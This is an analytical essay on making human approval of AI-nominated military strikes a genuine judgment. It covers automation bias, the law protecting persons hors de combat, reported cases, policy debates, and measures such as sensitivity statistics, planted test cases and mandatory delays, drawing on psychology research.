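# Designing strike confirmation so that the human approver really judges

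## Human confirmation of a strike and how it becomes a formality

Strike confirmation is the step at which a person decides whether to allow an attack that a machine has proposed. Armed forces now use software that searches video, intercepted signals and other data for people and objects to attack, and many of them require a human to approve each proposal so that someone can catch the machine's mistakes. But an approver who has said yes several hundred times, and has rarely had cause to regret it, may start approving proposals without checking them.

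Here, a *nomination* is a system's proposal to attack a particular person, and the *approver* is the human who must confirm or refuse it. *Perfunctory approval* is a confirmation that the approver would have given whatever the evidence on the screen showed. Engineers and psychologists have proposed several designs to counter it. Some make the approver wait, or judge before seeing the system's advice. Others show the system's confidence or the evidence against the strike, or add a checklist or a second approver. Researchers have tested these designs mostly in settings far removed from combat.

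### From sensor to decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone films a line of trees. A detection model marks a patch of pixels and gives it a label, such as "armed person", and a score between 0 and 1. Tracking software joins the detections from successive frames into one moving object, and another program may link that object to a phone or to a name on a list. The output is a position, a time, a label, a score and perhaps an identity. The score usually measures how well the pixels fit the label, but on a busy screen it is easy to mistake it for the probability that an attack would be lawful.

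The nomination then enters a queue. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas describes a demonstration of the Maven Smart System, targeting software that Palantir supplies to the US military. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how it identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Before that, he said, people moved detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. The manual process was slow, but a person saw the detection at each transfer.

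The approver typically sees a summary containing a still or short clip, a map, the label and score, a few lines of intelligence, and an estimate of who else is nearby. The full video may be a few clicks away or on a different network. Anything the software discarded, including other interpretations of the same pixels, does not appear at all.

The approve button does different things in different systems. In a planning workflow, it passes the nomination to the next desk, where someone assigns an aircraft and a weapon and a lawyer may review the case. The approver may be less careful because others will check later. On a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, the button can start the attack, and nobody reviews the decision after the operator. In both systems, time passes between approval and impact, so a man who was shooting when the camera recorded him may have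 his hands up by the time the weapon arrives.

An inattentive approver holds up a strike if the system needs authorisation to fire, but lets it through if the system can fire by itself. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sets out the usual terms for these two arrangements. Operators "in the loop" must authorise the release of force, while operators "on the loop" supervise a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have no more than a time-limited veto.

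The number of targets also limits how carefully an approver can judge each one. Lyngaas reports that retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, said his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. At a thousand a day, a single approver working around the clock would have about 86 seconds per target, and ten sharing the targets evenly would each have a little over 14 minutes per target. Kurilla did not say how many reviewers there were, or how many of the targets were people rather than buildings and launchers, so we can't work out anyone's actual workload from this figure. But approvers will have less time for each target if a force adds nominations faster than it adds staff.

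### The persons an approver must spare

Many of the facts that should stop a strike are unrelated to the target's identity. The central rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers anyone who is in the power of an adverse party, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness and therefore incapable of self-defence. In all three cases, the protection lasts only while the person abstains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. A wounded soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target. So does a soldier who merely retreats, since retreat is neither surrender nor incapacity.

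The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the core prohibition customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the treaty.

Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat or who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. An approver who fails to look is therefore still bound by the rule. It is less clear what counts as part of the "circumstances". Suppose the drone's video showed a man dropping his rifle, but the interface showed the approver a still from eight seconds earlier. One lawyer could argue that the approver had no way to know. Another could reply that the attacking force had the footage and chose to build a screen that left it out, which would make interface design part of complying with the rule.

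The approver can make two mistakes in applying the rule. A *miss* is approving a strike on a person who is hors de combat, and a *false refusal* is refusing a strike on someone whom the force may lawfully attack. A detector that labels people as armed, or a database that scores them for militia membership, does little to prevent either mistake. A fighter whose wound has put him out of action is still a member of the militia, but the force may not attack him as long as he does nothing hostile, so someone has to look at what he is doing now.

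### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. People follow bad advice even when other information in front of them contradicts it (an error of commission), and they fail to act when something is wrong but no alert comes (an error of omission). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Volunteers who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its recommendations against their training and against instruments they knew to be accurate. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

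In a strike, an error of commission means approving because the label reads "armed person" although the clip shows a man with a shovel. An error of omission is subtler. If the software has a surrender detector and it raises no alert, the approver may assume that nobody is surrendering. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same trap for experts who review nuclear safety cases. They treat silence as evidence, even when it reflects only the limits of detection or gaps in the training data. A surrender detector would probably have such gaps, since footage of people surrendering to a drone is scarce.

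The problem can persist even as systems improve. Stein, reviewing evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work, finds that even highly accurate systems lead experts to verify less for themselves, consider fewer hypotheses and notice fewer errors when the automation fails. Approvers need not be lazy for this to happen. Checking takes effort, and with a good system nearly every check finds nothing, so approvers learn that checking is not worth the effort. They also learn to take silence as a sign that all is well, because it nearly always has been.

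A unit that tracks throughput and overall accuracy will tend to reward approvers who confirm everything. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 nominations, 20 concern a protected person and the other 980 are lawful. An approver who confirms them all makes 20 mistakes, all of them wrongful approvals. A careful approver catches 80 percent of the bad nominations and wrongly refuses 3 percent of the lawful ones. That leaves 4 wrongful approvals and about 29 wrongful refusals, or 33 mistakes in all. The careful approver is slower and makes more mistakes, so only someone who weighs an unlawful killing more heavily than a lost opportunity will prefer that approver.

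Pressure probably makes matters worse. Bode, citing a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, notes that people defer more to machine output in the high-stress situations typical of war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. But technology alone does not determine the outcome. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS, another air-defence system with automated modes. It concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, and lists training, processes and policies among the causes of bias.

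### Four tests of a genuine judgment

If a click proves nothing, what would count as judging? Four conditions seem necessary.

The approver must have the relevant information, which under Article 41 includes what the target is doing at that moment as well as who he is, and enough time to use it. The approver must also have real power to refuse, which requires a refuse control that works and the ability to use it without ending their career. Finally, the decision must depend on the evidence, so that the approver would have refused if the screen had shown a man with his hands up.

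The first three conditions describe the approver's situation, and an inspector could check most of them by looking at the interface, the staffing and the orders. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* addresses these conditions, arguing that interfaces that hide uncertainty or limit the override make the operator's intervention more symbolic than substantive, on top of the bias, fatigue and overload that operators already face. It recommends putting more of the judgment into design and command decisions instead of treating the operator as the ultimate safeguard. That is sound advice, but a designer working two years before a strike cannot know that a particular man has just been shot, so whether he is hors de combat must still be judged at the final confirmation.

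An approver exercises judgment only if the decision depends on the evidence. This is hard to verify because it concerns what the approver would have done if the evidence had been against the strike. An officer who approves forty strikes in a shift may have carefully examined forty lawful targets, while another may have approved the same forty without paying attention. Their logs would be identical, so telling them apart requires measuring how they respond to cases in which the right answer is no. Bode describes a human who is present in the loop without affecting the outcome as "ornamental".

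The best-known allegation that human approval of strikes became a formality concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said about a system called Lavender. They said it scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked about 37,000 people. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each before approving it, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

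Measured against the four conditions, the officer's approval was partly a real judgment. His decision depended on the evidence about the target's sex, since a woman's voice on the recording would have changed his answer. But it apparently did not depend on evidence about whether the man belonged to an armed group, which was the question that mattered. Because nine in ten nominations were reportedly correct, he would have had no sign of this on a normal day.

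The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that the tool in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In December 2024 The Washington Post cited an Israeli intelligence official who said that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the army's data-processing systems, and that the tools do not decide autonomously.

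These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they say they did under them in the first weeks of a war. An officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds has still signed off on it. Records of how long approvals took would help settle the matter, but the army has published none. The 20-second figure is therefore a serious allegation by people who say they did the work, but not an established fact about the campaign as a whole.

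### Where the rules stand

No rule in force specifies how long an approver must look or what the screen must show. The main US text, a 2023 Pentagon directive, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Lyngaas points out, leaves open what is appropriate. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it applies to systems that wait for a human's approval. Even these categories are disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

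US targeting doctrine has moved towards less human initiative. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision, which Bloomberg reporters obtained and described in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, carried by The Straits Times. According to the revision, a human in the loop currently initiates actions, but the future it describes includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would turn the approver into a supervisor. The revision says the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human ...", but it gives no procedure for doing so, even though operations are expected to speed up.

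In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, The Straits Times reports. This is probably the order that *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described on 8 June as a push for faster adoption. The deadline passed in early September, so it is safer to treat "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the standard up to mid-2026 than as a settled one.

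Written guidance is also not always followed in practice. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But approval habits form after deployment, and a force that has stopped monitoring the system by then will not notice them.

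Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), *Rolling text* (2025), said that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" and provide understandable interfaces and training. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The clause on automation bias used the word "should" and named no specific measure. *Box IV* (2026), a March statement by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked delegates to delete the words that distinguished this group of measures from states' legal obligations.

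The draft had a larger gap, because it characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as one that finds, chooses and attacks its target without a human operator intervening. On a plain reading, this excludes a system that stops and waits for an approver, so the clause on automation bias does not cover the one arrangement in which a human approves each strike.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The day before, Armenia had welcomed the draft's safeguards "concerning reliability and bias", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms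 the need for human control and judgment but drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia and the United States insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch does not list the automation-bias clause among the cuts. Turkey said, in a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

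The convention's review conference then met in Geneva and closed on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the effort fell short. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and the expert group will also recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

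The European Union's AI Act legally requires that people who oversee high-risk civilian systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of this bias. The Act exempts military systems, so the design of the approver's screen remains a choice for each military and its contractors until 2028 at the earliest.

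## Measuring whether an approver is judging

To find out whether an approver's decisions depend on the evidence, someone has to compare how often he refuses strikes on people he should spare with how often he refuses strikes on lawful targets. A command is more likely to have simpler figures, such as the share of nominations its approvers confirm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Like a strike approver's log of approvals, that rate alone does not show whether the officers examined the cases.

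### Four approvers and one statistic

This example again uses a queue of 1,000 nominations, 20 of which concern people who are hors de combat. Approver A confirms everything. Approver B refuses 5 percent at random, without looking at the evidence, and catches one of the 20. Approver C looks at the evidence, catches 14 and refuses 49 lawful strikes. Approver D also looks at the evidence but refuses only when it is overwhelming. D catches 7 and refuses 5 lawful strikes.

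| Approver | Protected persons refused | Lawful targets refused | Override rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 0% | 98.0% | undefined |
| B | 1 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 5.0% | 93.2% | 0 |
| C | 14 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 6.3% | 94.5% | 2.2 |
| D | 7 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 1.2% | 98.2% | 2.2 |

A again scores well above C on accuracy. The override rate (the share of nominations an approver refuses) exposes A but is nearly the same for B and C. B would satisfy a commander who required approvers to refuse at least 5 percent of nominations as proof of their independence.

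The last column gives *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence:

d′ = z(share of protected persons refused) − z(share of lawful targets refused)

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50 percent gives 0, 84 percent gives about 1, and 5 percent gives −1.64. The theory assumes that each nomination leaves the approver with an impression of how much is wrong with it. These impressions vary, but if he can tell the two groups apart, they are stronger on average for protected persons. The gap between the two averages is d′. He refuses when the impression passes a threshold called the *criterion*.

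Approver B refuses 5 percent of both groups, so d′ is zero and the refusals are unrelated to the evidence. For C, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.2. D has the same d′ and is as good as C at telling who is protected, but misses 13 protected persons where C misses 6, because D demands more evidence before refusing. A high d′ therefore shows that an approver can tell the two groups apart, but the number of unlawful strikes he lets through also depends on his criterion.

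Approver A's d′ is undefined because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually apply a correction in such cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added half an incorrect response wherever a participant had made no false alarms. If an analyst adds half a refusal to each of A's groups, d′ comes out at about 1.3, a respectable score, even though A never refused. The score is above zero only because half a refusal is a larger share of 20 than of 980. Anyone who reports d′ for approvers should print the counts next to it.

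Twenty protected persons is also a small sample. An approver who catches 14 of 20 might, over the long run, catch from about 46 to 88 percent, which would put C's d′ between 1.5 and 2.8. The statistic also covers only one distinction at a time, so the Lavender officer could have scored very well at telling men from women and zero at telling fighters from civilians.

The larger obstacle is that nobody in a real operation has a list of the 20. If an approver wrongly confirms a strike, the man may be dead and the file may still describe him as a fighter. A command therefore can't compute d′ from its ordinary logs and needs another source of cases with known answers.

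### Why rare cases slip past

Even an approver who is trying may miss protected persons because they appear so rarely. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 volunteers look for tools among 3 to 18 overlapping pictures of objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening. When half the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent, with each volunteer viewing 2,000 displays and about 20 tools. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that people give up the search sooner after a long run of displays with nothing in them.

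In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff challenged that explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When the share of displays containing a tool fell from half to 2 percent, the miss rate rose from 10 to 31 percent among participants without the key. Among those with it, the rate rose from 4 to 10 percent, which was not a statistically reliable increase. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

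If approvers err in the same way, a button that recalls an approval would let them correct some of their mistakes before the weapon arrives. But these searches took less than 3 seconds on average. According to Chen and Howe, the effect persisted in later work on harder searches, even with a correction key or a forced confirmation of each answer. An "Are you sure?" box may therefore do little to help an approver who has to study a blurred figure on video.

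The low prevalence effect has held up well. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people trained for the job, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists demonstrations with mammograms, road hazards and moving displays. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no rise in misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

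Some kinds of protected person, such as a man raising his hands, one waving a shirt or one lying still beside his rifle, will be much rarer than 2 percent. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent for the 30 rarest, which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

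Instead of searching for protected persons, an approver may look for signs that the label "armed person" is right, and he will find such signs nearly every time. The security writer Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of a baggage-search experiment in which the target was present 98 percent of the time. Searchers became too ready to report it, and false alarms rose. The equivalent error in a strike is to see a fighter in a man who has just surrendered. Habit therefore favours approval whether the approver is looking for protected persons or for fighters.

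### Planted test cases at airports

A *planted test case* is a nomination with a known right answer, inserted to check whether the approver is judging. Real operations don't give a command such answers. Planted cases may also make approvers better at their work, because they make protected persons less rare in the queue.

Many airports already do this with *threat image projection*. The software merges a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, matching its colour and brightness to the objects around it. The screener decides whether to stop the bag and learns at once that the threat was fictional. The system also records the share of these threats that each screener detects. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, a screener whose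 detection rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

At one European airport, screeners detected 88 percent of the projected threats. That figure probably overstates how well they would detect real ones. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic, either because the object sat at an odd place or angle or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. The problem was worst for loose items in a tray, where they judged 65 percent of images unrealistic, compared with 8 percent for bags. Screeners who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test, so the scores are more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs would get through.

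Some evidence suggests that planted cases improve detection as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that used planted cases detected more threats than airports that did not, although the two groups may differ in other ways. The paper also reports four experiments in which students searched for letters among similar shapes, with test cases scattered through the series. In one experiment, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent with no significant change in false alarms. Feedback helped, but the benefit appeared even without it, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the letter feel less rare.

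The most worrying result for strike approvers is that participants got no better at detecting a letter they had to find but that never appeared in the test cases. Similarly, if a command planted test cases showing only men with raised hands, its approvers might get no better at noticing a wounded man on the ground.

The proportion of test cases was also high. The first experiment added 50 test cases to 250 real displays, which raised the share containing the letter from 10 to 25 percent. To reach the same share in the queue of 1,000 nominations, a command would have to add about 300 planted cases. Measuring an approver's judgment takes far fewer. Two a day would give each approver 20 in ten days, enough for a rough estimate.

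Chen and Howe hoped to recommend planted cases to breast-screening clinics but ended up advising against a clinical trial. They compared two arrangements with the same workload. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and added cases raised the share of images with a "tumour" from 4 to 44 percent. In a first experiment, which used letters, the added cases made people more willing to report a tumour, but the evidence that they improved sensitivity was weak. A second experiment with more realistic shapes gave much the same result, and both hits and false alarms rose. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tested seven measures. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

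The disagreement arises partly from differences between the tasks. Becker and colleagues had too few false alarms to calculate d′, so they inferred better sensitivity because misses fell and false alarms did not rise. Chen and Howe measured sensitivity directly, but against a second reader, which is a tougher comparison than a lone searcher. If planted cases only turned approver D into approver C, seven more protected persons would survive and 44 more lawful strikes would be refused. Many people would accept that exchange, but the decision belongs to commanders and lawyers, and planted cases would impose the exchange without anyone having decided on it.

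### Planting cases in a strike queue

A screener who misses a fictional gun only lets the bag through, but an approver who confirms a fictional nomination in an unmodified system sends its coordinates to a weapon. A military version of the test would need a guaranteed block on firing, located in the weapon's release chain and independent of the software that draws the screen. The safest rule would be that nothing fires without a live sensor track, which a recorded case cannot have. The system could also mislabel a real nomination as a test and block an approved strike, perhaps while soldiers under fire wait for it.

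The test cases must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues discuss preparing the whole image in advance and checking it for flaws, but this works only where baggage screeners can't see the actual bag. Drone approvers see the scene only through a screen, so a force could insert a complete recorded scene, but the map, the weather and the other feeds would have to match it. Little real surrender footage exists, so much of the material would need actors. Lawyers would also have to agree on the right answer in every case, which would tend to exclude doubtful cases and make the test easier than the real work.

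Some planted cases should show lawful targets, including odd-looking ones such as a wounded man who is still firing. If every planted case showed a protected person, an approver could pass by refusing anything that looked strange, and the command would have no estimate of how many lawful strikes he refuses.

Approvers will try to guess which cases are tests. This hardly matters at an airport, because the screener stops the bag either way. It also does no harm when an approver takes a man waving a shirt for a test and refuses the strike. But he might instead take a real case for a test, assume the weapon is locked, and confirm the strike to clear his queue. He might also learn to recognise the tests from a familiar actor or lighting that doesn't match the time of day, refuse exactly those, and confirm everything else without looking. He would then have an excellent d′ on the planted cases,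 which his commander might cite as proof of human control.

It is unclear whether any military plants test cases among live nominations. EDPS recommends simulated anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions and points to airport threat image projection as a model, but it does not name a military that uses such tests. A military that did use them might well keep the results secret. Becker and colleagues note that even the performance data from the airport system are classified.

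### Response time

Response time is much easier to collect, because software can log when a nomination opens and when the approver clicks. Short times are the most informative. If the clip lasts 30 seconds and the approver confirms after 8, he has not watched it all. A long time rules out very little, since he may have been writing a message or thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare items to wandering attention, which response time can't detect.

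Response time and detection also did not always change together in the experiments. Chen and Howe's added cases lengthened the average "absent" response from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds in their first experiment, without a convincing gain in sensitivity. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, test cases improved detection, although people spent about 7 seconds on "absent" displays with or without them. Fleck and Mitroff found that people sped up before they missed something, but by an average of 231 milliseconds, far too little to diagnose a single decision. The link may be even weaker on video, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays to something other than people giving up early.

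Checking whether an approver's times vary with the evidence would probably be more useful than checking his average time. Someone who spends 15 seconds on a clear case and two minutes on a confusing one is at least reacting to what is on the screen, while someone who spends 20 seconds on everything may not be. Averages are also easy to manipulate, because an approver who knows his commander is tracking his times can leave the nomination open a little longer before he clicks.

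## Mandatory waiting time before approval

An approver who confirms a strike after 8 seconds has not watched all of a 30-second clip. One remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum period that must pass before the approve control becomes active. A dwell time is easy to build and to write into an order, but it does not ensure that the approver spends the time judging the strike.

### The demand for time to deliberate

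The idea of a mandatory wait owes much to campaigners against autonomous weapons. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) lists five conditions for meaningful human control. Sharkey wrote it as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on such weapons. One condition is that the commander or operator have "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of targets", on whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, and on whom else it may harm.

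Sharkey bases his argument on a distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slower deliberation. When people reason automatically, they settle on one interpretation, build a story around it and ignore what is out of view. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone glances around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. Deliberation can correct the mistake, but it takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

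Sharkey rejected having a program select a target and a human approve it. He cited an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators working this way were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He was more willing to accept a program that offers a list of targets, provided that the human has time to deliberate about each, but he did not propose a timer or give a figure in seconds. A mandatory waiting time is therefore an attempt to meet one of his conditions within an arrangement he considers unacceptable.

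Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) were less categorical in a later working paper for ICRAC. They adapted Sharkey's scale of control and proposed rules for which level the law would require for each use of a weapon. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, had already told diplomats that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. Delaying the press with a timer can't give the approver that clarity.

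### Ways to build a delay

The simplest version disables the approve button for a fixed period, say 60 seconds, on every nomination. The timer should run only while that nomination is displayed on the approver's screen. Otherwise the approver could open ten nominations, wait a minute and confirm them all together. The designer must also decide whether the refuse button works immediately. If it does, an approver who sees a man with his hands up can stop the strike at once. But refusing also becomes the quickest way to clear a queue, and a tired approver may start refusing lawful strikes.

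The delay can also increase with risk, and its usefulness then depends on how the software measures risk. The detector's confidence score is the easiest measure to use, but a detector may be 97 percent sure that a man is armed because he is holding his rifle above his head to surrender. If higher confidence shortened the delay, his case would get a very short wait. The age of the footage, the number of people nearby or whether the target has stopped moving would be more relevant to whether the strike is lawful.

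In another version, the approver watches the clip for half a minute before the software's label and score appear, so he has a chance to form his own impression. He still knows that the software has nominated someone, which is a strong hint about what the label will be.

A viewing lock keeps the approval button inactive until the approver has played a set clip to the end or opened the most recent image of the target. This ensures that the relevant footage reached his screen, but the software can't detect whether he was watching. The experiments below tested timed delays, not viewing locks.

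### Thirty seconds before the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared a delay with two other designs. They showed photographs of meals to 199 participants recruited online, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients on the plate and suggested replacements, with reasons. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient.

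In two of the arrangements, participants saw the advice immediately, either with an explanation alone or also with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three used *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes the user think before accepting a recommendation:

- In the *wait* design, a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- In the *on demand* design, the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button to see it.
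- In the *update* design, participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Another arrangement had no AI. Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 questions, with a different arrangement in each block. The table gives the averages for finding the right ingredient to remove. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted.

| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
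|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overreliance | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people who used them still did far worse on these questions than people who had no AI to mislead them. For the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a statistically insignificant difference.

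These figures pool the three forcing designs, and Buçinca and her colleagues found no significant differences among the designs. The experiment therefore does not show that waiting works by itself. The 30-second delay may have helped as much as the other designs, or it may have helped less and the comparison was too small to show the difference.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Three of the 12 scored questions in each block had wrong advice, so the averages imply that people did about 5 points worse on the other nine. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes people relying less on correct predictions as well as on incorrect ones. In the earlier queue of 1,000 nominations, with 20 protected persons, shifts of the same size would mean that approvers spared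 about four more protected persons and refused about 49 more lawful strikes. The numbers for a real screen would be different, but any design that makes people more sceptical in general will produce some trade-off of this kind.

In the experiment often cited as evidence that people dislike forcing designs, participants rated those designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked them a little less, but neither difference was statistically significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation: when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they trusted and liked least. A commander who chose a screen by asking approvers which one they preferred might therefore pick one on which they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

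Buçinca and her colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, the trait of enjoying mental effort, and split the participants at the median. In the half who enjoyed it more, the forcing designs cut overreliance from 77 to 57 percent. In the other half it fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not statistically significant. Only the first half got significantly better at giving the complete answer when the AI was wrong, though both halves improved at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The first half also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones, while the other half rated the two kinds about equally.

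Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. This is discouraging for strike confirmation because judging whether a person is dangerous is much closer to an approver's work than choosing between rice and cauliflower. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and lower performance and trust.

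### Why more time had opposite effects

A wait might help because people need time to move away from the machine's answer. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer *anchoring*. People start from the answer in front of them, adjust it in the light of other evidence, and tend to stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, expressed this as a distorted form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

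final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each ratio measures how strongly a piece of information favours one answer over the other. For someone who weighs everything correctly, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the machine means β is greater than 1.

Suppose an approver starts out thinking a man is equally likely to be surrendering or fighting. The clip is six times as likely if he is surrendering, while the machine's label is four times as likely if he is fighting. Correct weighting gives odds of 6 to 4 that he is surrendering. If the approver overweights the label with a β of 1.5, it counts for 4^1.5 = 8 instead of 4. The same evidence then gives odds of 8 to 6 that he is fighting, and the approver confirms the strike.

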